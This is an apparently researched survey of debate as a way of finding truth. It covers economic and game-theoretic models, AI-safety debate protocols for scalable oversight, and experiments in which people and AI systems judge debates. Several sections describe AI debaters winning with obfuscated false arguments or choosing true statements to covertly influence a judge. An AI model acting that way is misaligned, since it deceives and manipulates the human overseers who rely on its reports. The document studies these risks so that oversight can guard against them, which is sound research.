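In a simplified example, a customer claims that a machine was faulty, and the arbitrator initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. If the machine was faulty, the customer has a 90% chance of holding proof. If it was sound, the manufacturer has a 30% chance of holding proof. The chance that neither produces proof is therefore 10% if the machine was faulty and 70% if it was sound, so their silence favours the manufacturer by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. An arbitrator who rules for the manufacturer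 whenever both are silent will be wrong in 5% of all cases. If the arbitrator instead investigates alone, with a 60% chance of finding proof whether the machine was faulty or sound (the average of the two parties' chances), finding nothing leaves the probability at 50%. Guessing in those cases produces errors in 20% of all cases.

The gain in this example comes entirely from the parties' unequal access to proof. If each had a 60% chance of holding proof, both procedures would produce errors 20% of the time. In a working paper with the same title, Shin (1997) attributed the general advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. This is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

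Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure is always better. In their adversarial model, each party produces its most favourable evidence, and the court relies on the difference between the two extremes. In the inquisitorial model, a neutral investigator averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is unbiased. Shin's result therefore depends on how the court combines the evidence.

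### A judge who can check only a few facts

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a judge who doesn't have time to hear everything. Suppose a council is choosing between two bridge designs and cares equally about five features, numbered 1 to 5. Each feature favours one design or the other, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and the better design is the one with at least three features in its favour. Two debaters know which design each feature favours. The council doesn't, and it has time to hear only two of these facts. Debaters cannot lie, and each can cite only features that favour their own design.

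Suppose first that only one debater speaks, and wins by citing any two features. The council then makes ten errors, one for each case in which exactly two features favour that debater's design. It makes only four errors if it requires both features to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A debater with three features to cite always has such a pair, but a debater with only two has such a pair in only four of the ten cases.

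The best possible rule produces five errors when both debaters cite one feature each at the same time, but three when one speaks and the other replies.

| Procedure | Fewest errors in 32 cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One debater cites two features | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both debaters cite one feature at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One debater cites a feature and the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |

The reply helps because the council can announce in advance which replies will count. Under one of the best rules, only feature 2 answers feature 1, and only feature 4 answers feature 3. If the first debater cites feature 1 and the second replies with feature 3, the council infers that feature 2 also favours the first debater, since otherwise the second would have cited it. The reply therefore gives the council information about two features. Debaters who speak simultaneously cannot give this signal.

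The value of a fact therefore depends on which fact it is used to answer, even though all five features matter equally. Neither feature 1 nor feature 3 counts as an answer to the other, so whoever speaks first wins an exchange over those two features.

Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people already think this way. They told 38 students that an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok. The students had to reply with one of four cities where it was improving. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Another 62 students were told that the opponent's city was Amsterdam, and 78% of them chose Brussels. Manila is no better than Cairo as evidence about the world's capitals, but if a debater doesn't mention it, listeners may suspect that education is getting worse there too.

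The improvement from four errors to three is small, and it requires a rule that few councils would think of. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules that distinguish Far Eastern cities from the others, the best debate with a reply produced seven errors, while one debater speaking alone still produced four. So a reply helps this judge only if the judge knows how to interpret it.

They also describe a procedure that produces no errors. One debater names three features as favourable, and the opponent wins only by showing that one of them is not. The first debater may lie, but the opponent knows the facts and will expose any false claim, so the council never has to check more than one feature.

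### Attacking one step of a long argument

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, extended this idea to an imagined debate between two powerful AI systems, judged by a human who could not solve the problem alone. They measured the judge's limits using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

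A judge with limited time can answer only fairly easy questions alone, but can answer harder ones with the help of one adviser. For example, if the question is whether a school can schedule all its exams without a clash, the adviser can present a timetable for the judge to check. But if every possible timetable has a clash, the adviser cannot prove this by presenting a single timetable.

With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists widely believe that it contains problems far harder than the exam timetable problem.

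A typical example is the question of whether White can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. White can do so if there is a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. With 30 possible moves at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games. One debater plays White, the other Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when a forced win exists, so the judge learns the answer from a single game.

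An argument can work like such a game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large piece of software. The critic claims that one function gives a wrong result. The software's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the system uses a different version. The judge only has to check which version the system uses.

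*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of such a debate the judge needs to read. Suppose one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation of s simple operations, each with two inputs, and the other debater points to one operation that is wrong. The judge needs to read log₂(s) bits (binary digits) to identify the operation, and three more for its two inputs and its claimed result. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

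The judge of a debate can provably decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, no debate can let the judge read much less. Only the judge's reading is limited in this way. The transcript may be very long, and the model assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

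### Errors that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate with reasonable effort. A debater of ordinary ability may know that such an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

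For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its divisors, and finding a divisor may be impractical. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no actual divisor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these thousand smaller claims is false but can't tell which. If only one is false, an opponent who picks at random will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but most disputes have no such shortcut.

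In prover-estimator debate, a protocol first proposed in 2025, the prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. If the claims are treated as independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it cannot show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

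Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover also wins, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that the probability of the conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the argument's parts change slightly. The argument about primes is unstable, because lowering the probability of each part from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. The prover would therefore need a different argument even if the number were prime. The protocol thus protects the judge from false claims but also rejects some true ones.

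An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's current authors found and fixed. The corrected definition uses the probability of each part by itself instead of its probability given the other parts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose both sides agree that a statistical method is justified if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the method is in fact unjustified, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If her opponent Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing an error. With ten independent picks, the chance is about 94%.

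If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the method, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support the method. If she must defend her claim about each paper with a similar argument, and so on through d levels, Bob's chance of following a chain of errors to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With five levels, Bob needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) attempts, while a full search would involve 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims.

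Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The newer protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately.

Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, as theirs does, needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to find a flawed claim. In such a protocol, anyone can ask for a verdict on a claim but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach verdicts. The earlier example needed only 23 bits because debaters with unlimited power already know where the error is and only have to point to it, whereas debaters with limited power have to search. To go beyond the limit, researchers would need to assume something about the structure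 of human judgment.

### Judges who err and debaters with other aims

All these protocols assume that the judge gets the last small question right, and only experiments can test that assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when debaters learn from a judge who sometimes errs. The debaters have to infer the judge's standard from the verdicts. For some problems, debaters who hear only correct verdicts make at most d mistakes while they learn. If k verdicts are wrong, they make at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes.

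Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposed debaters can never learn to answer but cooperating debaters can learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes. Opponents who choose arguments only to win may never produce the exchange that would reveal the judge's standard, while cooperating debaters can choose arguments to discover it. This is a mathematical case for deliberation, but it applies only when the parties are unsure what would convince the judge.

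A debate that ends in a correct verdict may still influence the judge in other ways that matter. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, an engineer arguing truthfully that a bridge will open late could take every example of delay from one contractor's record. The judge would reach the right conclusion about the bridge but also leave with a poor opinion of that contractor.

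In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly without losing. The shifts carry information about some other matter, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the judge also check for shifts that persist over several rounds. This check gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of influence they modelled.

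The table lists the main assumptions behind these results.

| Assumption | What follows if it holds | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reasoners share a common prior | They cannot knowingly keep disagreeing | They may disagree even after sharing all their evidence |
| Parties can hide facts but not forge them | A sceptical judge can treat silence as evidence | The judge may be unable to tell true reports from false ones |
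| The judge knows which facts a party holds | The party has to reveal them | The party can hide bad news by claiming to know nothing |
| The parties want opposite verdicts | Even a credulous judge hears the facts that matter | Both may leave out the same damaging fact |
| Each advocate's pay depends on winning | Both sides search for evidence | A single investigator may stop after finding one side's evidence |
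| A judge short of time knows how to interpret a reply | Hearing a reply reduces errors | One debater speaking alone may inform the judge better |
| An opponent can find the flaw in a false argument | A judge can settle problems far too large to check | An obfuscated argument can win |
| The argument is stable | Debaters with limited computing power can find the right answer | Protocols that guard against obfuscation reject some true claims |
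| The judge's verdicts are correct | Debaters can learn the judge's standard | A few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes |
| Debaters care only about the verdict | The judge needs to check only the answer | Debaters can choose true statements that serve another purpose |

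## Experiments on group discussion of questions with known answers

Anyone who models debate mathematically has to assume how well people recognise a good argument. Researchers can measure this by giving people a question with a known answer, letting them discuss it, and counting how many are right before and after. Most of these experiments involve deliberation rather than debate.

### A puzzle that groups solve better than individuals

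In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

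In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed it. If groups succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the task alone, about 38% of groups of five would succeed. The actual success rate was about twice that, and some groups succeeded even though no member had picked the right cards beforehand.

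Moshman and Geil tested only about twenty groups, and later experiments found smaller gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one experiment in which the success rate rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups, and another in which it rose from 20% to 63%. They also cite evidence that people improve on this task whether they compete or cooperate. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports that even specialists do not expect gains this large.

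### Separating arguments from confidence

Groups might do well simply because the person who is right is also the most confident. A 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek provides some evidence for this. Pairs solved easy mathematics problems, and when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether written arguments alone could change people's answers. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a printed justification from an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure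 that person had been. Students who had answered wrongly switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right answer. Students who had answered correctly switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong answer.

Another experiment used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

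Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument like this one. The more confident half switched at least as often as the rest (42% against 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument was wrong, it misled only one person in 26.

Trouche and colleagues then had Swiss students discuss the puzzle in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of the groups they analysed included someone who had solved the puzzle alone. All eleven adopted that person's answer, although in four of them someone else had been the most confident. In five groups, one student persuaded the others after they had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two related puzzles by themselves, so at least some had understood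 the reasoning.

Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic puzzles, where 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. They did worse on a third, in which a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first profit. Only 8 of 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, and confident children who were wrong often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children could do the sum but could not explain what was wrong with the tempting answer. Debaters have a similar problem when they cannot explain what is wrong with an obfuscated argument.

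### Estimates and factual questions

For many factual questions, no group member can prove the answer. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants wrote down their own guesses, then formed groups of five that had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions. They could then revise their individual guesses.

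After discussion, the average of four groups' answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. But the answers of one or two groups were not measurably more accurate than a plain average of their own members' first guesses.

The reason is that discussion reduced the error that people shared but also pushed the groups' answers further apart. Suppose people underestimate the height of a tower by 100 metres on average. Averaging more guesses will never remove this error. If discussion cuts the error to 50 metres but scatters the groups' answers widely, one group may still be far off, while the average of several groups will be closer to the truth.

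Error fell by less than 3% on questions that nobody discussed, so answering a second time did not explain the gain. Navajas and colleagues tried seven formulas for combining the first guesses, such as taking the middle one or following the most confident member, and the groups' answers were more accurate than the results of any formula. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

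How a group reasons also affects its accuracy. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes experiments in which some groups had to break each question into parts. To estimate the number of goals in a World Cup, for example, a group could multiply the number of matches by the goals in a typical match. These groups made somewhat smaller errors than comparison groups. Averaging the answers of people who used the method individually did not bring the same benefit.

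*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports experiments with larger groups, where people might be more inclined to follow the majority. The participants were 1,958 visitors to a science festival in eleven French towns, in groups of about 20 to 210. They worked alone on a problem for five minutes, then discussed it with the people near them for ten. On logic and mathematics problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's choice. On factual questions, such as the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, individual answers improved, while the average of all answers either improved or stayed about as accurate as before.

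This experiment had no comparison group that spent the extra ten minutes in silence, so some of the gain may have come from more time to think. Mercier and Claidière describe an earlier experiment that had such a comparison. Some groups of 11 to 25 people discussed a logic or mathematics problem, while others could only look at their neighbours' answers. The groups that talked improved faster. The majority was right in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards.

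Seeing other people's answers without their reasons can reduce the benefit of averaging a group's estimates. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed members of twelve-person groups their group's average estimate. Individual estimates improved but also became more alike. Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, and they cancel less when people make similar mistakes.

Discussion can also lower accuracy. In *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025), small groups voted on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true, with or without a chat beforehand. The chat made groups more accurate on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, but less accurate on those that individuals tended to get right.

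People copying one another could produce this pattern without any reasoning. If each of five people has a 60% chance of being right and they vote independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the group will be right only 60% of the time. When each person has a 40% chance, the group will be right 32% of the time with independent voting and 40% with copying. Copying therefore lowers accuracy on easy questions and raises it on hard ones. But people in these chats also shared related facts and raised doubts, especially about difficult statements, and their own beliefs about those statements ended up more accurate than the beliefs of people who had only seen each other's votes.

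### When members already agree

Discussion among people who lean the same way can polarize them. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe discussions in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city talked among themselves about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. On the whole, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups grew more alike.

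The participants answered policy questions with no agreed answer, so this experiment cannot show whether anyone became less accurate. Moving to a more extreme view can be correct. Suppose Ann and Ben start at 50% on whether a bridge will open by June, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour, which moves each of them to 80%. When they share their evidence, both should move to 94%. But if they had both read the same newspaper report, they should stay at 80%, because moving to 94% would count the report twice.

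An opinion can also harden without discussion. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) expects this to happen sometimes when a person with firm views receives a weak argument from someone who is not there to answer objections.

Groups also tend to talk about what all their members already know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had read all of it, more than four fifths of the groups chose this candidate. In other groups, each member read about only some of the best candidate's strengths, so that this candidate looked weaker to each member. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although their members together had all the facts.

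Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Facts that everyone knew came up more often. Members weren't deliberately hiding the other facts, but they had no reason to think that a fact only they knew would change the decision.

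Disagreement makes groups more likely to find the answer. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose a job applicant. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that began divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the applicants more intensively. They did better still when at least one member had favoured the best applicant from the start.

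### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A group whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate, who criticises the favoured plan whether or not they believe the criticism. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on this technique and found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than after receiving the recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, is closer to a debate between two positions, but the evidence for it was less clear.

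Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with appointed devil's advocates in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some groups, one member sincerely disagreed with the others. In other groups, a member argued the same position as a devil's advocate, and in one version the group knew that this member actually believed it. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas than any version of devil's advocacy.

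The two sets of results fit Mill's view that an invented opponent is better than none but worse than a sincere one. However, neither set of studies directly measured whether people reached a true belief. Nemeth and colleagues measured the quantity and quality of people's ideas, and many of Schwenk's experiments concerned business decisions whose quality is partly a matter of judgment. The results are therefore weaker evidence about truth than the puzzle experiments, but they are a reason to be cautious about debates that assign people their sides.

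### How far the results apply to experts

Discussion helps most when someone in the group has the right answer and can demonstrate it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to hold it at the start for the group to adopt it. One member may be enough for a mathematics problem, while a question of taste or judgment may require two thirds of the group. A member with the right answer must have the skill, time and motivation to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is correct.

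Even a question of pure logic can fail to meet these conditions. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) reports an experiment in which Argentine students judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from their premises. Some students judged arguments about neutral facts, and others judged arguments about abortion with the same logical forms. On the abortion arguments, students were right 67% of the time alone and 77% of the time in groups. But the majority's initial answer explained the groups' correct answers much better than the presence of a single member who had been right. Since 92% of these students supported abortion rights, the experiment provides little evidence about how an evenly divided group would behave.

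A lone correct member often failed to persuade the group on neutral facts too, and in such cases the group gave the right answer only 27% of the time. Most of the failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Massolo and colleagues had already found that groups did worse than individuals on such arguments, with about 50% correct compared with 61%. In one example, the premises are that no actress is a writer and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that not all writers are famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, and people who all believe a conclusion have little reason to look for a flaw in the argument for it.

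Most people who solved the puzzle about Linda were hearing the decisive argument for the first time, whereas experts on opposite sides of a long dispute have usually heard each other's main arguments many times. A short demonstration that the other side could check would probably have ended the dispute already, so most remaining disputes lack one.

Sometimes people lack the concepts they need to recognise the right answer. Trouche and colleagues discuss a 1993 study in which schoolchildren gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which the children had probably never learned, and the wrong answer may have been more sensible given what they knew. Scientists at the edge of their field may be in the same position. Trouche and colleagues also mention some probability problems on which arguments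 for the textbook answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it. Specialists had argued for years about whether the textbook answer was right.

The participants in these experiments also had little reason to resist a good argument. They had held their answers for only a few minutes, and a student loses nothing by changing their mind about the Linda problem. An expert may have published the disputed answer, trained students to defend it and won grants to extend it. A classroom puzzle does not reproduce those pressures, even when experts solve it.

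## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

Mill expected a calm bystander to learn more from an argument than the people having it. The most tightly controlled tests of how well a bystander judges a debate use AI systems as debaters. Researchers pick questions whose answers they know, so they can count the judge's mistakes. They assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and can rerun the debate with the sides swapped. Both debaters can be copies of one AI model with the same word limit, so neither wins just by being the better speaker.

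Most researchers who run these experiments want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. A layperson listening to two experts is in a similar position, so the results are also evidence about debate in general.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge who answers correctly after a debate might have answered correctly without it, so experiments need a comparison. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person who questions a single AI model is in much the same situation.

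Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than they do alone. Researchers can also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as real advisers do.

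### Debates about a hidden text

The earliest of these experiments used human writers in place of AI systems and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a question about a long story, two possible answers and an argument for each. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a reply to each argument. Judges who saw only quotations and had a few minutes with the story chose the right answer about 75% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and replies did so about 72% of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

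Since these judges could look through the story, they may have learned little from the arguments. Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, about 5,000 words long, and could show the judge short quotations that software marked as genuine. On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story before they decided.

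Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but all their debaters were AI models. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in both studies.

| Year | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | AI | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
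| 2024 | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The difference between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is only just significant.

Michael and colleagues read through the cases that judges got wrong. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which an opponent would have had a strong incentive to present. In nearly half of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, so a careless opponent is less helpful. A quarter of the mistaken debates ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

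The AI debaters of 2023 made no difference to judges' accuracy, probably because they were bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. When an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using an AI model to pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. In debates, being more persuasive helped the side with the truth more than the other side. Human judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or only read a transcript.

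All these gains depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every set. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, most judges did better after a debate than alone. But even weak judges did better still if they could read the article themselves.

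On questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. One moderately weak judge improved (p = 0.037), but another's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge did worse after a debate, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. Without an opponent, judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. The adviser chose correctly on 84% of the questions with no hidden article and no images, so the opponent did not raise overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy when the judges were weaker.

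If an expert is right nine times out of ten, inviting an opponent to every public debate will create some doubt about nine correct answers for each wrong one it might expose. Whether the debate is worthwhile depends on how reliable the expert is and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### Correcting people's beliefs about science

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate could correct beliefs that people already held, whereas readers of an unfamiliar story have no prior opinion about it. Their experiments collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes, with ten narrower questions on each topic.

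Participants first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific claims, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable. After stating their confidence, they read either a debate or a consultancy and answered again. The debates used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

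| What people read | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

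The p-value for the improvement after debate is 0.028. Carro and colleagues adjusted all their p-values upward because they ran many tests, and some could have produced low p-values by chance. Without the adjustment, the p-value would be about 0.003, based on the 19 people who switched to the right answer and the 4 who switched to the wrong one. Random switching would also have raised accuracy in this group, since more people began with the wrong answer than the right one, but it would have moved only 13 or 14 of the 23 switchers to the right answer.

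The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The two groups started from different points, partly because more of the consultancy group held a true general belief. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence. Neither the gain among people with a true general belief nor the larger gain among those with a false one is statistically significant on its own. Even after a debate, people who began with a false general belief were right less than half the time.

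### Related questions and voting

If people had learned something general from a debate, they should also do better on related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about the ban on supersonic flights and then answer whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

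Participants who read a debate about one question and then answered another were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benefit carries over to other questions, partly because 58.4% is so close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about. But the adjusted p-value is 1.0, so the result is also consistent with no carryover. The true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The researchers had also told the debaters to tie every argument to the general claim, which debaters elsewhere might not do.

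The highest human scores came from combining votes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements have an adjusted p-value of 0.028.

Most of this gain probably came from the debates, because the same people's votes were right less than half the time before they read a debate. Weighting the votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups. The voters also include people from the main debate experiment, so the voting results don't independently confirm that debate works.

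Discussing a debate in small groups, which barely changed people's accuracy, did make them more confident. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges and stubborn minorities

Weaker AI models were less reliable judges than the human results might suggest. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

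These models could already answer many of the questions, so Carro and colleagues also instructed some of them to start from a false general belief. Under this instruction, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly, from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their view if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction rather than judging the arguments badly.

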